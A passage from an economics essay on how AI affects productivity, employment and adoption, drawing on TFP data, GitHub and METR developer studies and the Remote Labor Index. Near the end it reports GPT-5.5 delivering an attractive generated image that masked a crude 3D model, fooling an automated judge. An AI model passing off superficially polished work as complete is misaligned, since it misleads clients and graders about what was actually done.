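| CSIS | Six measures of exposure to AI | After 2022, through 2024 | None predicted faster productivity growth |

Highfill and Samuels, of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, report the most favorable result, but it is hard to attribute to generative AI because only 5.2 percent of companies reported using any AI in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Their comparison also counts AI developers as AI users. The effect shrinks by more than half when they classify industries by AI use in 2018, even though the two lists of AI-intensive sectors largely overlap.

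Li found that professional services, one of the heaviest users of AI, increased its contribution more than any other sector. But information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not increase theirs. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Both findings can be true, because a sector's contribution also depends on its share of hours. A software company that doubles its output per hour and halves its hours becomes much more productive but doesn't necessarily contribute more to Li's measure.

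These tests can detect only large effects. Given Highfill and Samuels's margin of error, AI-intensive industries would need to pull ahead by roughly 1.2 to 2 points a year for the difference to stand out clearly. Luck similarly concludes that his result rules out effects big enough to move whole industries by 2024, but that it could have missed smaller gains inside firms.

### How large an effect should one expect?

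A simple rule gives the approximate size of the gain when a technology makes some tasks cheaper:

gain in TFP ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy's costs become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2 percent fewer resources. This first-order approximation works best for small changes, because a large saving also changes how much people buy and which tasks limit production.

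The Economist used the same reasoning for labor productivity. American workers spent 4.1 percent of their hours using generative AI in late 2024 and 5.7 percent by mid-2025. A review of studies in real workplaces had found average gains of 15 to 30 percent, so the added use was worth:

1.6% of hours × 15 to 30% = 0.24 to 0.48%

The Economist estimated that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth in a year. The magazine considered this almost certainly too high, since it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. The effect on total factor productivity (TFP) would be smaller still, because labor is only about 60 percent of costs.

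AI use has grown a great deal since mid-2025, and revenue allows a rough update. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose by about $108 billion in the year to autumn 2026. If half of that came from American businesses, they would be paying an extra $54 billion a year, or 0.18 percent of US GDP. The net gain would be about 0.2 percent of GDP if the AI created twice as much value as they paid for it, and about 0.7 percent if it created five times as much.

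Even a gain of that size is hard to detect in productivity statistics. The December revision alone added 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth over the year, more than the low end of either estimate. Labor productivity growth has also varied by several percentage points from one quarter to the next.

Automating half of all remote work would be a different matter. That work accounts for 23 percent of US wages, or about 14 percent of all costs if labor is 60 percent of the total. With AI workers at 10 to 15 percent of the human wage, the saving is 85 to 90 percent:

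0.60 × 0.23 × 0.85 to 0.90 ≈ 12%

Whether this would stand out depends on how quickly it happened.

| Time taken to automate half of remote work | Addition to yearly TFP growth |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.0 points |
| 5 years | 2.4 points |
| 10 years | 1.2 points |
| 20 years | 0.6 points |

The gain would exceed all the TFP growth of the internet boom if it were spread over five years. Over 20 years, it would roughly double the present pace of TFP growth, but growth would still be slower than during the boom.

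The result does not depend on how AI companies set their prices. If they charged nearly the full human wage, their customers would save little, but the economy would still replace $100,000 of labor with perhaps $10,000 of computing. The gain would appear as profit at the AI companies. As at the bookkeeping bureau, TFP would rise even before the displaced workers found new jobs.

### Acemoglu's forecast

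The best-known use of this rule is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise US output by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, sets out the steps:

1. Language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by wages.
2. It would pay to automate only 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
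3. AI would save about 30 percent of the labor cost of each such task.
4. Labor is about half of the tasks' total cost, so the total saving would be about 15 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives 0.7 percent, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Erdil accepted Acemoglu's estimate as reasonable for slightly better versions of the language models of the time, but objected that Acemoglu had held AI's abilities nearly fixed for a decade. To illustrate the problem, Erdil reproduced a 2016 list of what AI could and could not do. The list omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. He expected most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it could not yet do, so his long timelines do not assume that AI's abilities will stay narrow.

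By The Economist's inputs, the AI that Americans were using in mid-2025 was already worth 0.5 to 1 percent of TFP:

0.60 × 5.7% of hours × 15 to 30% ≈ 0.5 to 1.0%

That would amount to most or all of Acemoglu's projected ten-year gain in the first year or so. Official statistics cannot confirm it because a gain of that size is too small to detect. But AI's abilities and use have grown so much since 2024 that his inputs are no longer a sensible basis for a ten-year forecast.

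### What flat TFP rules out

By the same rule, automating 1 percent of remote work should raise US TFP by about 0.24 percent. Adjusted TFP grew 0.7 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, or about 2.3 percent in total. If AI had caused all of that growth, it would have automated between 9 and 10 percent of remote work. If it had caused only the growth above the 2005 to 2022 pace, it would have automated less than 3 percent.

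AI had almost certainly not replaced a quarter of remote work by mid-2026. That would have added about 6 percent to total factor productivity (TFP), and something else would have had to offset most of that gain. But TFP data can't show whether AI was doing 1 percent of remote work or 5 percent. The difference is about 1 percent of TFP over more than three years, which errors in the utilization adjustment alone could hide. Someone who expects full automation in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2045 could both have predicted a share in that range for mid-2026, so flat TFP is weak evidence for either date over the other.

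TFP is an even worse guide to the automation of AI research, which many people with short timelines expect to come first. If AI took over the work of 10,000 researchers who each earn $1 million a year, the saving would be at most $10 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of US GDP. AI research could therefore be fully automated without any visible change in national productivity until the resulting models spread to other work.

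## Why do gains on single tasks shrink before they reach output and jobs?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review of research in which AI typically made people 15 to 50 percent more productive at a task. If every task in every remote job sped up by that much, US total factor productivity would rise by roughly 4 to 9 percent, but its adjusted growth from early 2023 to mid-2026 was only about 2.3 percent.

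Gains shrink partly because most people still use AI for only a small part of their working day, but the gains also shrink where people use it heavily. Programming is the best place to see this, because programmers took up AI early and their software records every step between writing code and releasing a product. Researchers have mostly studied the first steps. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programmers, of which nine measured the time a task took, four counted saved changes and one counted lines of code.

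### From lines of code to released software

Programmers save their work in commits, which are bundles of related changes. When they finish a piece of work, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the project. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release for its users.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared changes in the two groups' activity. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents such as Claude Code, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which are given a task and return a pull request. The table gives the increases in activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

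| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up gains measured on different people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 while others adopted agents later, so nobody observed a single group raising its commits by 180 percent. But the gains shrink in every column, not just the summed one. Releases are also a rough measure of final output. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so output may have risen by more than 30 percent.

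Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human steps between code and product. If writing code takes half the effort behind a release, making it instantaneous can at most double the number of releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one step and the human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, while at one or above, enough of either could make up for a shortage of the other. At 0.25, extra code is of little use until someone has done the next step. They got the estimate by fitting a simple model with two adjustable numbers to the autocomplete data alone.

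When they applied this model to agents that work alongside developers, it predicted far fewer commits and pull requests than the developers produced. That suggests agents have started to take over steps beyond writing code. With autocomplete, the increase in pull requests was about 30 percent as large as the increase in commits, and with these agents it was 60 percent. For releases, the same ratio was 28 percent with autocomplete and 19 percent with agents, though the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it fell.

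People also don't necessarily use more software when more is available. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the boom in coding agents, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the larger monthly batches got no more total use in their first three months than the smaller ones before them. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or users have no time for them. App store data also exclude the software that firms write for themselves, which may account for much of the value.

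### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them. The company measured output by pull requests per developer, which more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also got bigger, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

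AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and found a 1.46-fold gain. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used AI tools themselves. AI could still have caused that part, for example through automated code review, but so could something else.

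The extra code about doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company turned to AI reviewers, which covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent. Humans reviewed 68 percent, down from 89 percent, and commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. The steady rate of reversals makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it would not reveal code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

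Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits Patel's complaint that models do not learn a workplace the way an employee does, since working on old code requires learning the many past decisions behind it. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference. The company was close to a best case, according to He and colleagues, because it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI.

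Developers made heavy use of that freedom. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Some of the money replaced spending on Cursor, another coding tool, which the company dropped in February. Even so, using this customer's payments to Anthropic to measure the work AI did for it would badly overestimate how fast that work was growing.

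The two studies point to different reasons why the gains grow over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers gained more as they accumulated experience with AI, and AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three new model releases. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, and found that their gains jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The difference matters because only better models are progress toward full automation. He and colleagues' test of whether new models increased the gains was weaker, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the comparison would miss any improvement that reached everyone in the same month.

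### Trials with experienced developers

In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on others. Over 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4 percent for the new recruits. Those figures correspond to uplift of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both margins of error include zero effect.

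METR doesn't trust these results, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving out tasks like that can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10 percent, and one 20-hour task that it shortens to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and about 18 with it, an uplift of 2.1x. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured uplift is only 1.1x.

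METR therefore considers its estimates a probable lower bound. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favored AI, and still found a speedup of only about 20 percent. But it inferred the missing gains from those METR had observed, so it could not find a gain much larger than any in the data. Task choice also biases the estimates upward. Developers told METR that they now chose different tasks because AI was good at them, and a task taken on only because it has become easy may not be worth the hours it would have taken by hand.

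The trials and the GitHub data differ in what they measure and whom they cover, which makes their results easier to reconcile. METR measured the time a given task takes, while commits also increase when people take on more tasks. METR's volunteers were experienced developers, many working on mature projects, and He and colleagues found little gain on such projects. Among GitHub users, the quarter who had been most active before adopting agents raised their commits by 62 percent, compared with 217 percent for the least active quarter.

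### Where does the saved time go in other jobs?

AI also speeds up other office work. In a study described in The Decoder's *Why AI productivity gets lost between benchmarks and the balance sheet*, an AI assistant helped customer service workers resolve 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour. The Economist took its figure of 15 to 30 percent for real workplaces from *AI and jobs* (2025), a review by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The review explains that field experiments capture how people behave at work but isolate AI's effect less cleanly than laboratory experiments do.

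A faster task helps an employer only if the worker does something useful with the time saved. Suppose AI saves a bookkeeper four hours in a 40-hour week. She spends one hour checking the AI's figures, one on longer breaks, one on a report nobody reads and one on a new client. AI has saved 10 percent of her week, but only 2.5 percent of the week has gone into work somebody pays for.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined whether such savings affected earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI should affect most, including accountants, lawyers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records through December 2024. Workers who used chatbots earned no more than comparable non-users and worked the same hours. The data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily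 users and for workers who reported large productivity gains.

Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. AI had created some of those tasks, such as checking its output and writing rules for its use. Earnings and hours do not measure output, so the Danish workers may have produced more without being paid for it. The data also end before coding agents became common.

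*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), an International Labour Organization review covering seven countries, likewise found that workers reported saving only a few percent of their hours.

Executives report larger productivity gains from AI than their own estimates of its effects on revenue and employment imply. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 734 financial executives that the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks and Duke University conducted near the end of 2025. Asked directly, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by about 1.7 percent at small firms and 2.1 percent at large ones. They also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gave an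 average gain in revenue per worker of 0.6 percent.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, because firms are still learning to use AI and better products take time to sell. The executives expected the lower figure to reach 1.8 percent in 2026, close to the gain they already perceived in 2025. But an expectation is weak evidence, and the executives may have overestimated the gain, as METR's developers did. Both figures are also the executives' estimates of what AI caused, not numbers from their accounts. If a firm uses its savings to cut prices, revenue per worker will understate the gain.

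The survey also suggests that few firms outside software use AI intensively. Large firms expected to spend a median of $258 per employee on AI in all of 2026, less than a third of what the company in He and colleagues' study spent per developer on Claude Code in April.

In one retail case, the gains did reach sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments on a large online shopping platform, where AI features made visitors more likely to buy. The added sales are revenue for the platform, but the economy gains less if those shoppers would otherwise have bought the same things elsewhere.

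### Has AI cost young workers their jobs?

If employers kept output the same and used AI to save labor, the effect would appear in employment. So far the clearest sign of this concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, through June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022. In less exposed occupations, employment of people the same age had grown about 10 percent. The exposed group was therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace:

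0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Older workers show no such gap. Employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

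Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Some of it opened before ChatGPT was released, it narrows when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Other evidence points toward AI as a cause, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Other studies do not settle the matter:

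- In Norway, where a larger share of workers used generative AI in 2025 than anywhere else in Europe, researchers examined records of all employees through March 2025. They found a slight decline among young workers in exposed jobs that chance could explain, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026).
- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard did find fewer young workers in exposed occupations. But firms that encouraged the use of chatbots cut back no more than firms that did not.
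- Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes two more American studies. One found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI, while the other found less hiring of young workers, though part of that decline may predate ChatGPT.

Timing explains some of the disagreement, since the Danish and Norwegian data stop well before the American data, but not all of it, because the American gap was already 15 percent by July 2025. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with blaming AI. If AI were already doing juniors' work, the firms that use it most should be the first to need fewer of them. However, a firm that hasn't adopted chatbots might still hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve or because its clients now use AI themselves.

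If AI is the cause, the age pattern fits what happens in programming. Senior staff already check juniors' work, so an employer can replace juniors with AI without building a new system of review. Replacing the senior staff would remove that check.

### Which losses would full automation remove?

AI that could do every remote job could also check the code and bookkeeping that AI produces, so people would not need to. Where human review limits output today, AI is either not good enough to work unchecked or not yet trusted to do so. The shift to AI reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied suggests that human review is already becoming less of a limit.

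Coordination is probably the better evidence that full automation is still some way off. Before a team releases a product, somebody has to decide what to build, settle disagreements, find out what users want and judge whether the result is ready. People do nearly all of this work from a computer, so AI capable of full automation could do it too. The small increase in releases suggests that current agents mostly cannot do this work, at least in public software projects. Some delays would remain even with full automation, because a client would still take a month to try a new product and a regulator would take a year to approve it.

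Lower quality would disappear under full automation almost by definition, since AI that makes worse products than people do has not fully automated their jobs. This makes the unpopular new apps hard to interpret. If people ignore them because they are bad, they are evidence that AI still lacks something human developers have. But people may ignore them because they already have enough apps, in which case their unpopularity is not evidence about what AI can do.

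If AI did the whole job, no employee would have spare hours, so the waste of saved time would also disappear. The fact that so much time is wasted does show that AI is doing parts of jobs rather than entire ones. But the amount wasted depends heavily on managers. Two firms with the same AI could each save four hours a week, and one could turn all of that time into sales while the other got nothing from it.

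Full automation would remove every cause of this shrinkage except weak demand. Even if perfect AI programmers released a million apps a month, people would still have limited time to spend on their phones. Firms would instead use far fewer programmers to produce the software people already want, and the gain would appear as lower costs. Flat app usage therefore doesn't rule out full automation. Much stronger evidence against it would be a company that has full access to such AI, spends freely on it and still employs hundreds of developers.

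## Could slow adoption hide AI that is already capable enough?

American factories needed about four decades to replace steam power with electricity, and their productivity surged only toward the end. The economic historian Paul David used this case to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. The case is now the main precedent for the view that very capable AI could still have small economic effects.

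### Electricity, then computers

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of David's 1990 paper. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power that drove factory machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity's share passed half by 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). After about three decades of growing less than 1 percent a year, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, with faster growth in nearly every branch.

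The delay had a lot to do with the design of factories. A steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners built factories with several floors around the engine. Many of them first used electric motors to turn the same shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build on a single story, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners already had factories that still worked.

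Four decades overstates the adoption lag, though. David and Wright report that electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when the price of power from utilities fell substantially. Before that, electricity was often too expensive to justify switching. Once power was cheap, electrification reached nearly 80 percent in only 12 to 15 years. Higher wages after the end of mass immigration from Europe gave factory owners another reason to reorganize.

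Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US TFP growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989. David argued that a technology of this kind needs new skills, forms of organization and regulations, which typically take "decades, rather than years." Productivity did surge in the late 1990s, and Sytsma notes that most economists now credit information technology.

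David also discusses a simpler explanation by the economist Daniel Sichel. Computers and software made up so little of the economy's capital that they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth, however well firms used them. The same could be true of AI, since customers spend on it less than 1 percent of what employers pay for remote work.

### The productivity J-curve

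Reorganization can also distort productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) notes that national accounts record a new machine as investment but mostly ignore the time a firm spends training staff and redesigning its work. While firms make these unrecorded investments, they appear to produce less with the same resources. Later the investments raise output, and firms appear to have become more productive for no visible reason.

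Suppose the bookkeeping bureau's staff work 20,000 hours a year and produce $50 of output per hour. They spend 2,000 hours in the first year and 1,000 in the second cleaning up records and learning to work with AI. The new system raises output per hour of client work by 5 percent in the second year and 10 percent in the third.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on client work | 20,000 | 18,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
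| Hours on reorganization | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Measured output | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $997,500 | $1,100,000 |
| Reorganization, valued at $50 an hour | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Measured output per hour | $50.00 | $45.00 | $49.88 | $55.00 |
| Output per hour including reorganization | $50.00 | $50.00 | $52.38 | $55.00 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the first year, then grows more than 10 percent in each of the next two. If the reorganization work is counted as output, productivity never falls, and it grows about 5 percent a year once the system is in use. Measured TFP has a further error. If the $150,000 that the bureau invested in its new system has to earn 20 percent a year, $30,000 of the extra $100,000 in year 3 is a return on that investment. Measured TFP would be 10 percent above its starting level, but the correct figure is 7 percent.

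For a whole economy, the error is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of measured investment × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Measured productivity growth is too low while investment in the new technology is growing faster than the stock of capital, and too high once investment slows. When the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that correcting for hidden investment linked to computers and software raises the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. AI's own effect was still small then.

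The unmeasured investment could be larger now. American businesses may be paying OpenAI and Anthropic about $54 billion a year more than they were a year ago, or 0.18 percent of GDP. If firms spent another three dollars on unrecorded reorganization for each of those dollars, about 0.5 percent of GDP would have gone into assets that the statistics miss. That is enough to account for the fall in adjusted TFP over the year to mid-2026. But the three-to-one ratio is a guess, and the figures would be just as weak if firms were spending heavily on a technology that disappointed them. Only a later surge in productivity would let us distinguish the two explanations, and Brynjolfsson's claim in early 2026 that the surge had begun was premature.

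The J-curve explains weak productivity much better than it explains low AI revenue. A firm reorganizing around AI has normally started to pay for it, so its payments should rise before its productivity does. Explaining low revenue requires a different lag, in which firms have not yet bought the AI or use it very little.

### Why a firm might wait

Even a small firm has to settle many things before it can hand work to AI. The table gives examples for the bureau, with an assessment of how much of this preparation a sufficiently capable AI could do itself.

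| Obstacle | At the bureau | Could AI deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Client records are spread over email, paper files and three programs | Mostly, once somebody gives it access |
| Security | Somebody must decide which accounts an AI agent may open | It can propose the settings, but the owner has to approve them |
| Liability | The bureau pays if a client's tax return is wrong | It can make fewer mistakes, but it cannot take over the legal responsibility |
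| Regulation | Some documents need the signature of a licensed person | No, unless the law changes |
| Redesign of work | Staff who entered figures now have to handle unusual cases | It can draft a plan, but people have to agree to it |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that individual developers and young startups adopt products like Claude Code many months before a large food company does. He said a developer can start using Claude Code almost at once, but at a big company the lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. The company's leaders also have to see why they should spend, say, $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels down, and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers.

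Firms also pay people to help them adopt AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Some of that money presumably goes toward fitting AI into a client's business.

### Is AI like a new employee?

In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called slow diffusion "cope," an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. He quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, and that AI with general human abilities could do whatever they do. Patel thinks AI would fit in more easily than immigrants, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers also risk hiring the wrong person, but they could run another copy of an AI that had already done well.

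The comparison works best for small jobs without legal requirements. A business can hire a freelance designer in the morning, share a folder and have a first draft by evening, without reorganizing anything. An AI as capable and reliable as the designer could start just as fast.

It works less well where somebody has to answer for the result. An employee can lose a job or a license, and can sometimes be sued. Skilled immigrants face this obstacle too. A doctor who trained abroad, however able, usually has to pass exams and complete years of supervised practice before treating patients alone in the United States. Firms also have reason to introduce AI more cautiously than they would a single new employee. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule will get some clients' returns wrong, but a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake in the same week.

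The number of new workers also matters. According to David and Wright, immigration from Europe to the United States averaged a little over a million people a year in the decade before 1914, or about 1 percent of the population. AI that replaced all remote workers would be like a far larger group arriving at once, and firms have no routine for hiring on that scale.

But some integration costs come from the weakness Patel complains about, AI's inability to learn on the job. If a firm has to spend six months documenting its procedures for an AI, that is largely because the AI cannot pick them up as a new employee would.

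AI is getting better at the technical part of integration. In February, Amodei said that models' limited skill at operating a computer was one of the things holding back their use. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a model that could install software, test it and fix problems it saw on the screen. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the remaining work of integration will mostly be decisions that people insist on making themselves. Those decisions can take months, but firms that hesitate will have to compete with new firms that never had an old system to replace.

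### Months or decades?

Amodei told Patel to expect AI's spread through the economy to be "extremely fast, but not instant." He thinks the models' abilities are growing exponentially and their use in the economy follows on a second exponential, which he described as "much faster than any previous technology."

Amodei did not claim that slow diffusion was hiding human-level AI. He said that if the system he expects, a "country of geniuses in a data center," existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know. He thought that even this system would not be "infinitely compelling" to buyers, but that it might let revenue grow three- to tenfold a year when it was already in the hundreds of billions. At that rate, the industry's revenue would take between one and two and a half years to grow from about $200 billion today to $2 trillion to $3 trillion, the amount that full automation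 of remote work would bring in if sellers charged little more than computing costs. Amodei runs a company that benefits when people expect fast growth, but its sales have grown about as fast as he said they would.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect widespread adoption of AI to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organizations and laws change, and they expect it to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also think AI needs real-world experience to become reliable, as self-driving cars did. If so, slow adoption would also hold back AI's abilities, and a firm that waited for a reliable product might help to delay it.

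The two sides are partly measuring different things. A bank that buys Claude Code for all its programmers adds to Anthropic's revenue within a month, but reorganizing the bank so that it needs far fewer people could take many years. Rapid revenue growth is therefore good evidence against slow purchasing, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly organizations change. Their case is strongest in medicine, law and other work where regulators or courts decide what AI may do. It is weaker for design, marketing and most software, where a customer can take the cheaper offer.

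### Do firms lack the time or a reason?

Many firms have barely begun to use AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. Most American firms are small, and the survey does not measure how heavily firms use AI.

Adoption may be low because firms have tried AI and found little use for it, rather than because they are slow to adopt it. Executives expected to spend a median of $258 per employee on AI in 2026. A large firm would reach that figure if 2.5 percent of its employees were programmers who used AI as heavily as those in He and colleagues' study, and nobody else used it. So the low figure could mean that most firms are late to adopt AI, or that AI is so far worth a lot of money in only a few jobs.

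The response to new models is more informative. If slow adoption were the main limit, firms' use of AI would rise steadily whether or not the models improved, but if the models' abilities were the main limit, use would jump when a better model came out. In programming, customers seem to respond to a new ability within months, judging by Anthropic's surge in early 2026 and the jump in Claude Code users' gains after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

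Learning to use the tools well takes longer. Even at the company He and colleagues studied, which pushed its developers to use AI, the gains and spending built up over many months. Most firms push less hard, so the same change could easily take them two or three years.

### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct way to tell whether AI is unable to do the work or just slowly adopted is to give it the work without the obstacles to adoption. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 240 freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The AI receives the client's brief and the necessary files and delivers the finished work, without needing approval from a legal department.

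Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers past work along with its brief. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and $632.60. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

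The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 percent. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), Fable's first published score was 16.1 percent, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if it had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent.

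Part of the increase came from a better set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticized each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The remaining failures are therefore stronger evidence of the models' limits. Even with the software, the files and plenty of time, Fable 5 produced work that was not good enough on 84 percent of the projects.

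Some failures were easy to miss. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety overestimated the success rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of two to three, partly because it could not use the design software well enough to check the work. A client who has been fooled once has a good reason to keep hiring human freelancers.

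At such success rates, it can be sensible not to use AI even for the work it can do. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Suppose a client tries it on every project before hiring a person, and the projects it completes cost as much as the average one. The expected saving is:

0.158 × $632.60 ≈ $100 per project

If Fable uses its whole budget, the client loses $50 on each attempt, not counting the time spent checking the result. Trying AI first would save money if the actual cost were well below the budget, or if the client could tell in advance which projects AI would complete. Otherwise, AI that can do one project in six might hardly be used, even if neither habit nor regulation slowed its adoption.

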